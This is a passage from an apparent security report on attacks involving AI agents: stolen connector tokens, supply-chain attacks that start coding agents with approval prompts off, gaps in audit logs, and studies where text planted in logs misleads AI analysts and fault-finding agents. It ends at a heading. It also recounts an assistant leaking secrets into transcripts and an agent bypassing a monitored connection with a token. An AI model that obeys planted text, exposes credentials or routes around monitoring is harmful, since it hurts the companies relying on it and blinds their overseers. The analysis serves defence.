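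On 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active tokens for the Drift connection, including the longer-lived refresh tokens. Salesloft believed at the time that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were safe. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google revoked those tokens and told all Drift customers to treat any token stored in or connected to the platform as potentially compromised. The damage was limited because the email tokens gave access only to accounts connected to Drift, not to other accounts at the same company.

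Google and Salesforce disagreed about the size of the campaign. Google said the campaign had compromised hundreds of organisations and potentially affected more than 700. According to SecurityWeek, Salesforce said the attackers had reached only a small number of its customers' accounts. The figure of 700 includes organisations that may have lost nothing, so it is best read as an upper estimate of how many had to investigate.

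It is also unclear whether the attackers went on to break into other systems. Larsen and colleagues describe a search for keys that might open them, but don't report an intrusion that used one. Cory Michal, security chief at AppOmni, which sells protection for this kind of connection, told Help Net Security (*Hundreds of Salesforce customer orgs hit in clever attack*) that many of the victims were security and technology companies. He raised the reasonable but unconfirmed concern that the theft could be the foundation for a much larger campaign.

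Nothing in these accounts suggests that Drift's AI did anything wrong. The same theft would have worked against a chat tool with scripted replies that held the same tokens. AI products add to this risk mainly because they are useful only when they can reach a company's data, which encourages customers to connect them to many systems.

### From publishing rights back to the agent

A stolen credential can also give an attacker a better place to plant a prompt injection. Credentials for publishing software are especially useful for this, because developers install updates from suppliers they already trust, and those updates may run on the same machine as their coding agent.

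Amazon's coding agent, Amazon Q Developer, has an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025 an attacker added malicious code to the extension's public repository. According to Amazon's security bulletins, the attacker used a GitHub token from the project's automated build system, and the token had wider permissions than it needed. To get the token, the attacker submitted a proposed change that extracted it from the build system's memory when the system built the change. The release process automatically included the malicious code in version 1.84.0, which Amazon distributed to users.

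The code was supposed to start the agent on the user's machine and instruct it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. The call to the agent failed because the attacker had made an error in the code, so the failure is little reassurance about the controls. Amazon said that the code changed nothing in any customer's environment, and it replaced the credentials and released a clean version.

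A month later, attackers did much the same to Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects, and this time their code worked. According to the maintainers' advisory, the attack began with an automated check on the titles of pull requests. The check inserted each title into a command without making it safe first, so attackers could put their own commands in a title. This was an ordinary programming flaw that involved no language model. The check ran with a token that could write to the repository, and the attackers used it to trigger the project's publishing process and make that process send them the key for npm, the public registry where developers get JavaScript packages.

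On 26 August 2025 the attackers used the key to publish malicious versions of Nx, which remained available for several hours. When a developer installed one, a script searched the machine for credentials and posted them in a new public repository under the developer's own GitHub account. Security companies including StepSecurity and Wiz found that the script also looked for coding agents from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. If it found one, it started the agent with permission prompts switched off and instructed it to search for files likely to hold secrets. Wiz later reported that attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make thousands of private repositories public. In the graph's terms, one publishing key led to the machines of everyone who installed the package, and then to whatever the credentials on those machines opened.

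In both attacks, software running under the user's account started the agent and supplied the instruction, so it arrived where the user's own request would normally be rather than in outside content such as a bug report. A harness that labels web pages and tickets as untrusted would not have labeled it. Limits on what the agent may do without approval could still have helped, but the Nx script was able to turn off the approval prompts because the user controls those settings.

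An attacker can also bypass the model by changing the files that the harness loads. The suspected North Korean group altered Claude Code settings files in its victims' internal repositories. Help Net Security explains that launching the agent would then automatically download a backdoor, a program that gives the attacker a way back in. The victims' developers had good reason to trust these files because they were in their own company's repository.

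Other attackers mainly target the public supply of agent software. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that a criminal group known as TeamPCP published tampered copies of servers for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools. The group also inserted malicious code into GitHub repositories that coding assistants copy. Its credential-stealing program hides files in the folders where those assistants keep their settings. Some of the malware Google examined contained text about biological and nuclear weapons, probably to trigger a safety measure in an AI security scanner's model, so that the scanner would refuse to process the file and miss the harmful code.

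### Attackers with agents of their own

In most of these cases, attackers either targeted the victim's AI product or turned it against its owner. Attackers also run their own agents against ordinary systems, and a company that uses no AI is still exposed to those attacks.

In September 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) presented the two kinds of case together. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes the tracker's main example, which Mandiant investigated in the second quarter of the year. An attacker, probably after money, had broken into an organisation's cloud servers. The attacker used a coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of written instructions for agents to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of credentials in less than six hours. The agents managed the scanning for vulnerable systems,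 fixed problems as they came up and switched between network addresses without anyone directing them. They compromised thousands of third-party credentials.

The six hours cover planning, building and running the theft, but not the original break-in, which gave the attacker computing power and legitimate addresses to work from. CyberInsider reports that Google saw nothing new in the techniques, only in how quickly and independently the system combined them. That speed lets an attacker do much more damage before a stolen credential is revoked. The 12 days between the first known misuse of the Drift tokens and their revocation would be long enough for 48 consecutive campaigns of this length.

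Google separately found an exposed server running a system called Recon, which soon became a working dashboard for sorting, checking and managing more than 23,800 harvested secrets in real time, including keys for cloud and AI services. That number doesn't show how many of the secrets still worked or how many victims there were, since one company can lose hundreds. The checking is probably more important. A thief with thousands of keys used to have to work out which were valid and what each one opened, which was tedious and gave owners some time to revoke them. Automating that work amounts to exploring the graph by machine, and it leaves owners less time.

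The September report also said that Google had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. Two months later, Google had evidence that attackers had gone further. According to Help Net Security, investigators found a server with a set of agents that compared popular web applications before and after a security patch, worked out what the patch had fixed, wrote an attack on unpatched copies and launched it. Google called this the first time it had seen attackers automate the discovery and exploitation of flaws with no person involved. The server also held data stolen from victims, but Google's account doesn't give the number of intrusions the agents achieved by themselves.

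Running agents costs money, which gives attackers a reason to steal access to AI. Resellers offer stolen access to language models for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process). Biometric Update reports that the advertised price of a stolen AI account more than doubled on average during 2026, and also mentions the theft of a model key from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In April an attacker used an exposed GitHub access token to rent powerful processors at a victim's expense. Google also suspects one group linked to China of running openly available models on servers the group had broken into, where no AI company can monitor the prompts. An attacker can therefore use AI access stolen from one company to look for credentials at the next.

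Google's analysts see a weakness in the ready-made attack tools that several groups adopted in 2026. Help Net Security reports that these tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave traces in network traffic and code that make them easier to detect. Those traces help defenders only if someone notices them and revokes the credential before the agents have finished using it, which may now mean within a few hours.

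## How monitoring gaps hide other failures, and how logs create new ones

Traces of an attack can get lost at six points before they reach the person who should respond. Suppose again that the bug-report assistant reads the release key at 2 a.m. The software may create no log entry. It may create one that omits what the agent read, or one that attributes the read to the developer whose token the agent was using. A supplier may hold the entry where the company can't see it. The entry may be in the company's own log but missing from the screen that staff check, or it may be on that screen among thousands of others. Each of these gaps hides different failures and leaves a different question that an investigator can't answer.

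### Actions that leave no entry

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software, can read whatever its user has permission to read. When it summarises a file, the customer's audit log normally records the access. On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio found that Copilot sometimes returned a file's contents without creating a log entry. He explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* that he noticed this by chance while testing a product that needed the entries, and that a user could also cause it deliberately.

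This gap mainly hides theft by people with legitimate access. An employee about to join a competitor could have used Copilot to go through confidential files. An investigator could not have found out later which files the employee had seen, or that there was anything to investigate.

Microsoft rated the flaw "important" and told Korman that a full fix would be out on 17 August 2025. It did not give the flaw a CVE number (the identifier for a publicly recorded software flaw), because it would update Copilot automatically and customers had nothing to install. On 14 August it told him it had no plans to notify customers. But the update could not restore entries already missing from the logs, and customers who didn't know about the gap had no reason to distrust their older records. Korman also says that Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.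 If so, the logs were unreliable for much longer than the six weeks between Korman's discovery and the fix.

All of this is Korman's own account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* gives the same dates but relies on his post, so it doesn't confirm them independently.

There is better confirmation for a similar gap in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) describes a simple test of whether the audit log recorded the administrative changes that Microsoft's documentation listed. In August 2025 the researchers created an agent, changed its settings and waited 24 hours for the entries to appear. Four kinds of change left none:

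- changes to how users sign in to the agent
- changes to the recording of its conversations in App Insights, a Microsoft monitoring service
- sharing the agent with other users
- publishing a new version of it

Together, these omissions could have hidden a chain of failures. Someone with editing rights could have opened an agent to anonymous visitors and turned off the recording of its conversations. Microsoft's usual log entry for a Copilot conversation requires a signed-in user, so the visits would not have been logged either. An investigator could not have determined when the exposure began, who caused it or what data had leaked. Datadog Security Labs presents this as a possibility and reports no case of it.

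Microsoft reproduced the problem, rated it "important" and fixed it by early October 2025. When the researchers tested again, all four kinds of change appeared in the log. By 13 November, changes to sign-in and to conversation recording no longer appeared reliably. Microsoft worked on another fix, but in March 2026 its engineers said they could not reproduce the fault, and the entries were still unreliable when the researchers published their findings on 10 March. An entry that appears only sometimes may be worse than one that never appears, because an administrator who tests it once and sees it will probably stop checking.

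### Entries without the content or the right name

A log can have an entry for every action and still lack the details an investigator needs. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, give the example of a log that shows an agent querying a database but omits both the query and the result. They also prove a theorem about such omissions. If a company requires a user's approval before an agent uses a certain tool, but its log has no field for approvals, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, no matter how many events it contains. Nian and colleagues say the result isn't deep, but it means that a single missing field can make a whole group of rules impossible to check from the log.

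Such fields are often missing in practice. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite a study that ran existing agent records through a program that checks rules about the order of events. The records rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the program could do little more than flag risky kinds of action.

Prompt injection is the failure most easily hidden when logs leave out content. Suppose the log records that the bug-report assistant read the release key and posted a comment, but doesn't include the text of the bug report or the comment. An investigator can't tell whether a stranger planted an instruction or the model made a mistake on its own. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), which sets out design principles for agents that use tools by themselves, also warns that the two are hard to tell apart afterwards without a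 trace of the agent's decisions. The company needs to know which happened, because planted text stays in place and may work again.

Failed attempts can matter as much as successful ones. In another example from Nian and colleagues, an agent looks up customer records and then tries to send an email. A policy check blocks the email, the agent rewords it and tries again, and a person approves the second version. The log shows only the query and the final email, so an investigator can't tell whether the agent was doing routine work or getting around the policy.

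Log entries under the wrong name mainly hide the use of stolen credentials. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) notes that when an agent calls a service on a user's behalf, the service often logs the call as if the user had made it. An entry under a developer's name could come from the developer, the assistant or a thief with a copy of the token, and an investigator can't tell which. A credential that identifies both the person and the agent would let the investigator distinguish the developer from the assistant, but not the assistant from someone who had stolen that credential. Attackers can also pick misleading names, as the suspected North Korean group did when it named its GitHub tokens after Copilot.

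The problem grows when agents pass work to one another, because the log may show the last agent's call but not the agent or person that started the task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "attribution gap" for authenticated calls that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. It cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person in all their environments. The paper infers that, if the survey is representative, accountability is absent from about three-quarters of deployments. That inference goes too far, because an organisation that can trace actions in nine of its ten environments would also fall outside the 28%.

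### Records that nobody sees

When an agent runs on a supplier's computers, much of the evidence of what it did is there too. In 2025 the security company Radware demonstrated an attack called ShadowLeak, in which a single email with hidden instructions could make ChatGPT's research agent send data from a user's Gmail inbox to an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* (2026) explains that the data left from OpenAI's cloud, so security software on the user's computer or the employer's network could not detect the transfer. The email service may have a record of ChatGPT opening the inbox, but the user had asked it to do that. Without OpenAI's records, the employer can't establish what data was taken or where it went.

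OpenAI responded to ShadowLeak by restricting how ChatGPT opens web addresses. Radware's Zvika Babo then found a way around the restriction and reported it in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed the flaw in mid-December. During those months, customers could check for either leak only by asking OpenAI.

In other cases the customer has the record but the interface doesn't show it. Google's Gemini Cloud Assist explains a customer's cloud logs in plain language. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025) reports that the assistant showed its summary but hid the full text of the underlying log entry unless the user expanded it. A user could read a summary distorted by planted text without seeing that text. The attackers who used the stolen Drift tokens deliberately created a similar gap by deleting their export jobs from the list administrators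 see, while leaving the underlying logs intact. Investigators who know where to look can usually recover the hidden information, but someone who sees only the interface can't confirm that anything is wrong, so the stolen credential or planted text keeps working.

Staff can miss even a clearly visible log entry among many others. If a company's agents make 20,000 tool calls a day and its alert rule wrongly flags one in 200 of them, staff receive about 100 false alerts a day. If they have time to check only 20 alerts, chosen at random, they have about a one in five chance of seeing the alert for a real theft. False alerts can hide any failure, but they do the most harm after a credential is stolen, because the attacker may need only a few hours.

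Noise also makes it hard to tell which step caused a visible failure. Shah and Kathrotia cite Who&When, a benchmark of logs from failed multi-agent runs. The best of the three methods first tried on it identified the responsible step in only 14.2% of cases. Those methods were early attempts, and the benchmark covers failures in general, so the figure doesn't measure how well a security team with current tools would trace an attack. An attacker can also add noise deliberately. Shah and Kathrotia propose a detailed logging design but acknowledge that it does not prevent an attacker from flooding the harness with events.

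### Why an empty log is weak evidence of safety

A company that searches its log and finds nothing may conclude that nothing happened. How far it can rely on this depends on how much misuse the log would have caught. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, makes the relationship exact. Let p be the probability of misuse before anyone looks at the log, and c the share of misuse that the log catches. If the log never raises a false alarm, the probability of misuse after a silent log is

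p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)].

The numerator of the fraction is the chance that misuse occurred and the log did not record it. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that no misuse occurred, since the log would show no misuse in that case either.

Suppose someone has misused 100 of 1,000 agents, so that p is 10%. A log that catches 80% of misuse flags 80 of these agents and misses 20. It flags none of the 900 agents that nobody misused, so 20 of the 920 unflagged agents, or about 2%, have been misused. If the log catches only 20% of misuse, 80 of the 980 unflagged agents, or about 8%, have been misused.

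| Share of misuse the log catches | Misused agents with a silent log | All agents with a silent log | Probability of misuse after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 905 | 0.6% |
| 80% | 20 | 920 | 2.2% |
| 50% | 50 | 950 | 5.3% |
| 20% | 80 | 980 | 8.2% |
| 0% | 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

The 10% is only an illustration, but a different starting figure would not change the pattern. Finding nothing in a poor log barely changes the company's estimate. Microsoft 365 Copilot left some file reads out of the log. The share recorded was zero for those reads, so a customer could learn nothing about them by searching the log, however well it recorded everything else.

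The share also depends on who is misusing the agent. A log might catch 80% of accidental misuse because accidents mostly involve commonly used actions. An attacker who knows which actions go unrecorded will choose one of those, so the bottom row of the table applies.

A long period of silence can be misleading for a similar reason. Suppose the misuse continues for two months and the log has an independent 80% chance of catching it each month. Two silent months would then reduce the probability of misuse from 10% to about 0.4%. But if the log misses the misuse because the software never creates an entry for it, the log will miss it again in the second month, and the probability will stay at about 2%, where it was after the first. Monitoring gaps often persist in this way, so a clean record over several years may be worth little more than a clean record over one month.

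One of Nian and colleagues' own measures can't distinguish a phase of work that never happened from one that nobody recorded. They suggest that agents might have to log the start and end of every phase so that missing entries are noticeable, but they leave the question open. A missing record can also mean that somebody has removed or changed the entries. Only two of the agent logging approaches that Nian and colleagues surveyed offered any protection against undetected changes.

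A company can at least estimate what its log records by deliberately carrying out an action and looking for the entry, as the Copilot Studio researchers did. It has to repeat the test from time to time, because two of the entries Microsoft restored in October had become unreliable by November.

### Secrets in logs and transcripts

When a system records more, the absence of a record is better evidence that nothing happened, but recording also copies sensitive material to new places. For an agent, the main one is the transcript, the running record of everything the model has received and produced. If a command returns a password, the password goes into the transcript, and if an outside provider runs the model, the password goes to that provider too.

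TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* covers two cases that the security company NordLayer uncovered. In one, an engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed changes to a program. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file for an access token to GitLab, a code-hosting service. The file also held production passwords, a token for the personnel system and credentials for a business-analysis service. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks and sent its contents to an outside AI service each time. When it later worked in a fresh copy of the project that lacked the file, it retrieved all of the computer's environment variables (settings that programs read when they start), which exposed more passwords. It then reported that it had leaked secrets into the session's output and recommended replacing them.

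NordLayer sells AI Scout, the product that observed this session, and TechRadar's report includes no confirmation from the company concerned, so the details are a vendor's account. The mechanism is not unusual, though. The assistant was following the project's instructions and no attacker was involved, but the credentials were now in 10 transcripts as well as one file. Anyone who gained access to those transcripts could use the credentials. Deleting the file would not have removed those copies, so the only safe course was to replace every credential, as with the secrets in the Drift customers' support cases.

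The second NordLayer case shows how an agent can bypass the monitored route. A company's official connection to its internal documentation did not let an assistant open certain pages, so an employee asked whether an API token would provide another way in, and it did. A log kept only at the official connection would not have recorded what the assistant read with the token.

An agent's records can also become public. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) describes how API keys ended up in packages that developers published, because the packages included hidden files where the coding agent stores its state. Developers can prevent this by inspecting a package's contents before releasing it, and toolmakers could exclude the files automatically. A specialist interviewed for the article expected vendors to leave most of this work to their customers.

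### Instructions planted in logs

Almost every log contains text written by strangers. A web server typically records the address a visitor requested, the browser name sent with the request and any username that failed to log in, all of which the visitor can choose. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) argues that designers should assume attackers can put text of their choice into the records, word for word. When only people read logs, such text could confuse them but rarely did more. If a language model reads the log, the attacker's text becomes indirect prompt injection, and the attacker needs no account or password to deliver it.

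Liv Matan of the security company Tenable found this weakness in Gemini Cloud Assist. In a test described in Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025), researchers sent a cloud service a request containing planted text. The service logged the text, and when a mock customer asked Gemini to explain the log entry, the explanation included a link to a page designed to steal the customer's password. Gemini could also look up information about the customer's cloud resources. Tenable thought an attacker could have used this to put confidential details into a link, but did not demonstrate it.

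Tenable reported the flaw in December 2024, and Google said in March 2025 that it had fixed it. Google stopped showing clickable links in log summaries, which closed the route Tenable had demonstrated. But the model still has to read text written by strangers to summarise the log, and planted text might still affect what the summary includes.

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested whether text planted in logs could hide an attack from an AI security analyst. They generated artificial log entries, added text to the malicious ones and had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. They tried four styles of planted text and four levels of defence, the lowest being a plain prompt with no protection. Each condition had 120 malicious entries.

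Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never got the model to label a malicious entry harmless. Text written as if by a security administrator succeeded 68% of the time without a defence, and 15% of the time when the prompt marked the log fields as untrusted data. Summaries were more vulnerable. Text that imitated the log's own formatting distorted 96% of them without a defence, and 38% when the model could only answer in a fixed form. Without a defence, the distorted summaries left the attack out, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. None called the entry harmless outright, so a check for the word "benign" would have missed them all.

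Averaged over all tasks and styles, the attack success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with the strongest one. This average makes the defence look more effective than it is, because it includes two styles that hardly ever worked. An attacker who chose the best style for each task would still have succeeded between 20% and 38% of the time. These rates come from one older model reading artificial logs, so they shouldn't be applied directly to current products.

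An attacker can now use the same request to probe a company's website for a weakness and to deliver text that persuades the AI analyst to overlook the probe. The request is still in the log, but a person who relies on the analyst's summary may never open the entry.

The consequences are worse if the AI can act on what it reads. Many companies use agents to diagnose faults in their systems from telemetry, meaning logs, performance measurements and traces of requests. In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2026) attacked such agents without any account on the system. They sent requests that caused errors, and the records of those errors contained a plausible but false explanation and a harmful remedy, such as installing software from the attacker's source, going back to a version with known flaws or weakening a security setting.

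The researchers tested every combination of three applications, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and the three harmful remedies, running each of the 36 combinations five times. The agent adopted the attacker's remedy in 90% of the 180 trials. Another model judged whether the agent's remedy matched the attacker's, and a manual check of 20 trials found no mistakes. Even GPT-4.1 in the more elaborate agent design adopted the attacker's remedy in about 82% of trials. Newer models might resist better, but these results give little reason to rely on the model alone to resist the attack.

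Ten standard prompt injections all failed when tried three times each in the set-up that had been easiest to attack, and the agent recognised more than half of those attempts as malicious. Blunt orders also failed in the security-analyst experiment. The successful text looked like an answer to the question the agent was already working on. The agents also tended to add true details about the system, such as the exact version of the server software, to the false diagnosis. These details would make the remedy more convincing to an engineer asked to approve it, so human approval is weaker protection here than it seems.

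Pasquini and colleagues then replaced everything a visitor could have written with neutral placeholders before the agent read the telemetry, and none of the attacks worked. This was practical because a fault-finding agent seldom needs a visitor's exact words, and because a company can identify in advance which kinds of entry its software produces. If the company overlooks one kind, text planted in those entries will still reach the agent. The bug-report assistant could not use the same defence because it needs the stranger's words to do its job.

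False data can mislead an agent even when it contains no instructions. In an invented example from *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026), a coding agent recommends software libraries according to how often they have worked for its users. An attacker sends false reports that secure libraries fail and that a malicious one succeeds, so the agent starts recommending it. Placeholders would not help, because the harm comes from the reported results. Suggested safeguards include comparing the reports that users' machines sent with those that arrived, and checking whether one customer or key accounts for most of the reported failures.

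An attacker can also forge a record of where text came from. In the replay study cited by Shah and Kathrotia, one planted line defeated a simple origin check in most of the runs the check would otherwise have flagged. The check relied on statements inside the tool's output. It worked again once the researchers linked each result to the tool call that produced it, because planted text could not change that link.

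### How much to record

A company might respond to monitoring gaps by logging everything, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* comes close to recommending this. It advises developers to log an agent's inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected. It also recommends that companies using agents protect these logs and make any tampering evident.

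Logging full prompts can expose whatever people type or paste into them, including medical details, complaints about a manager or a customer's private data. Splunk's *Getting Started With Copilot Log Analysis for Security in Microsoft 365* explains that Microsoft deliberately leaves the text of Copilot prompts and responses out of its general audit log, just as it leaves out the body of an email. One reason is privacy, because administrators who can read the log would see what employees wrote. Another is security, because an attacker who took over one administrator's account could collect the whole company's secrets from one place. Microsoft keeps the text in eDiscovery, a tool for legal and compliance searches that requires special privileges and several steps to use.

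One reply is that structured records of tool calls, with the secrets removed, are often enough. For the bug-report assistant, such a record might show that the agent, working for a named developer, read the file containing the release key at 2:03 and posted a public comment at 2:04. It would also show which rule permitted the read and whether a required approval was missing. Anyone who saw this record would know that the key needs replacing, even though it contains neither the prompt nor the key.

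The log would not show why the agent read the file. To find out, an investigator needs the text of the bug report and possibly the model's output. Shah and Kathrotia suggest keeping such text in a separate store, encrypted or open to only a few people. The log would hold a pointer to the text and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the text. They also suggest replacing identifiers with hashes computed with a secret key, so that entries about the same item match but a reader without the key can't work out what the item is. Most staff could use the log without seeing anybody's conversations, and an investigator with permission could still retrieve them.

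A program that removes secrets from logs can easily find an Amazon key, which has a recognisable beginning, but it may miss an ordinary password in the middle of a command. Tool-call records therefore need restricted access too, especially because a list of the files an employee's assistant has opened can reveal a lot about the employee.

Privacy and investigation conflict most directly over how long to keep the full text of conversations. An agent with long-term memory can store a planted instruction and act on it months later. Shah and Kathrotia want a company to keep any conversation that contributed to a memory for as long as the memory exists, because otherwise nobody could trace the instruction to its source. A company that deletes conversations after 30 days to protect its employees' privacy would have to delete the memories too, or accept that it may never be able to trace some of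 them.

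## Two compromises followed control by control: Cline and METR

In February 2026 someone published an altered version of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, using a token that Cline's developers thought they had deleted eight days earlier. The following month a stranger got an API key from METR, which evaluates AI systems, by asking a METR researcher's agent for it. Cline and METR have both published accounts detailed enough to show which controls failed, in what order, and where a single change would have prevented the later failures.

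### Cline's issue-sorting agent, 21 December 2025

On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers added an agent to their GitHub repository to sort and answer issues (the bug reports and requests that users file there), much the same job as the bug-report assistant's. In *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account, Rizwan (2026) names two settings that made the agent dangerous. Any GitHub user could start it by opening an issue, and it had a shell, so it could run any command its machine would accept. The title of each issue also went straight into the model's prompt.

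The first control to fail was therefore the list of permitted tools. An agent that labels issues and drafts replies does not need a shell. In *Clinejection*, the security researcher Adnan Khan advised limiting it to reading files and running a few necessary GitHub commands. With those limits, planted text could still have produced a foolish reply, but it could not have made the agent run an attacker's program. Restricting who could start the agent would also have worked.

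Cline had been more careful with the agent's other permissions. The agent's job could write to issues and read the code but not change it, and it held no publishing tokens. The only secret it could access directly was the key for calling the model. Judged by these permissions alone, a stranger who took over the job would have gained very little.

The build cache, a store of downloaded components that GitHub keeps between jobs to save time, connected the issue-sorting job to the publishing tokens. Jobs that run on a repository's main branch share one cache, whatever their permissions. The issue-sorting job could put files there, and another job, which published a test version of Cline every night, loaded files from the cache and ran them with access to the publishing tokens. An attacker who controlled the low-privilege job could therefore gain control of the high-privilege one. Willison (2026),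 in a note also called *Clinejection*, observes that keeping the important secrets away from the agent had limited the damage a prompt injection could do, until the cache undid that separation.

If the release job had ignored the cache, the attack would have stopped here, even with an attacker in full control of the agent. Khan estimates that ignoring the cache adds a few minutes to each build. This measure is easy to miss, though, because someone reviewing the agent's permissions would have found nothing about releases.

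Cline also required a maintainer's approval for production releases, and told Khan that this had reduced the exposure. But the approval applied only to the production release job, and the nightly job's tokens could publish a production release without going through that job. The two marketplaces that carry Cline's editor extension tie a token to the publisher, and the npm registry ties it to the package. Cline used the same publisher and package for its test and production versions. If it had released the test versions under a separate name with their own tokens, a thief who took those tokens could have reached only the people who had chosen to run the test versions.

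### An unanswered report, 1 January to 9 February 2026

Khan found the flaw in late December. He reported it on 1 January through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email to Cline's security address. He wrote to one of the developers on 8 January, messaged the chief executive on 18 January and emailed again on 7 February, which got him a ticket number. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes.

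The fix took Cline half an hour, but the report had gone unread for 39 days. Cline has since called this response time unacceptable and says it is setting up a formal process with deadlines for answering reports.

How much an earlier answer would have helped depends on when the thief got the token. Bargury (2026), in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, found that somebody opened an issue with planted text in Cline's repository on 28 January. If that issue led to the theft, Cline had 27 days to prevent it by removing the agent. After the theft, removing the agent would only have kept other people out. Cline could stop the thief, who already had a working token, only by revoking the token or making npm refuse it.

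Khan's own precautions were also flawed. He tested the attack on a copy of Cline's repository that was public until recently. According to Bargury, the tests were visible from 2 January, and the issue of 28 January reused their wording. A private copy would have hidden the tests, but it might not have protected Cline. Aikido Security had already publicly described the same kind of misconfiguration, and anyone looking for examples could have found Cline's.

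### The token that survived the clean-up, 9 to 17 February

Once the flaw was public, Cline began replacing every credential the nightly job had held. It replaced the tokens for the two extension marketplaces, but someone deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active.

The team did check npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, saw no active tokens, and took the job as done. The exposed token didn't appear on that page, and Rizwan does not explain why. According to npm's documentation, access tokens are tied to individual users, and giving a token access to an organisation lets it manage the organisation's settings and members but not publish its packages. The organisation's page may therefore have been the wrong place to look for a publishing token, but this is an inference that Cline has not confirmed.

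This was a simple monitoring gap, in which a live credential was missing from the screen people were using to look for it. Testing whether npm still accepted the supposedly inactive token would have revealed the mistake on 9 February. Cline's rules now require this kind of check on the credential itself.

Cline had a second chance the next day, when Khan received an anonymous email from someone who claimed to hold its credentials for npm and OpenVSX, an extension marketplace, and said they still worked. Khan passed the email on to Cline, which replied on 11 February that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and revoked the old ones. Cline said it had also checked every release since 21 December, including 41 npm versions, against its own records and found nothing unauthorised.

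That audit was thorough and showed that nobody had yet used a stolen token to publish anything, but it did not address the email sender's claim to be able to do so. According to a timeline in Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), Cline replaced its credentials a second time on 11 February. If so, it missed the same token again. In a letter that Khan reproduces, Cline dates the mistake to 9 February and admits that it should have looked into the warning more carefully.

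The attack also depended on npm still accepting the stolen token. Cline had already moved to trusted publishing, where the registry accepts releases from an identified build job with a temporary credential. But *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) reports that, as far as the package's public metadata showed, nobody had switched off the older method, so long-lived tokens still worked. Switching it off would have made the stolen token useless for publishing, whichever token Cline deleted.

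### Eight hours on 17 February

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The official advisory, listed in the OSV vulnerability database as *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026), records one substantive change, which was that installing the package also installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source AI agent. Cline's own program was identical to the one in the previous release. Besides revoking the correct token, Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the altered one as withdrawn at 11:30, about eight hours after it had appeared.

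Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that StepSecurity, an outside company monitoring npm, flagged the release at 11:40 UTC, 14 minutes after publication. An ordinary user account had published it, although earlier releases had come from Cline's automated build. The release also ran a new script on installation and lacked a provenance attestation, the signed record that links a package to its source code and the job that built it.

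StepSecurity sells this monitoring, and the detection time is its own figure. But the warning signs were in npm's public records, and Plate's company, Endor Labs, identified the same ones. Cline could have watched for them too. Neither Likhith nor Rizwan says when anyone at Cline first heard of the bad release, which went out in the middle of the night in California. An alert that woke someone whenever a release came from outside the normal build would not have prevented the publication, but it could have cut the eight hours to well under one.

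Likhith puts the number of downloads at about 4,000, and The Hacker News (2026) repeats the figure, crediting it to StepSecurity. It looks plausible, since Plate gives 418,545 downloads of the package for the 30 days to 17 February, or about 4,700 every eight hours at a steady rate. If the 4,000 downloads were spread evenly, fewer than 120 fell within the first 14 minutes, so nearly all of them happened after there was enough public evidence for an outsider's software to raise an alarm. The number of people affected is harder to judge because automated build systems also download packages, and one machine can do so many times. According to The Hacker News, Microsoft saw only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day.

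Likhith and Plate disagree about how dangerous the unwanted program, OpenClaw, was. Likhith treats it as a serious foothold for an attacker because it can run a permanent background service with wide access to the machine. Plate says that the altered package never installed or started that service, and that the episode was more like a prank. The script only installed the package, which supports Plate's view. The advisory rates the severity as low.

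The low rating is based on what this person chose to put in the package. The same script could have installed a program that steals credentials from every machine it reached. An attacker with access to the nightly job could also have taken the marketplace tokens, which worked until 9 February. According to Snyk, the editor extension has more than five million installations, many of which update automatically. Cline's audit found no unauthorised version of the extension.

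### How the thief got the token

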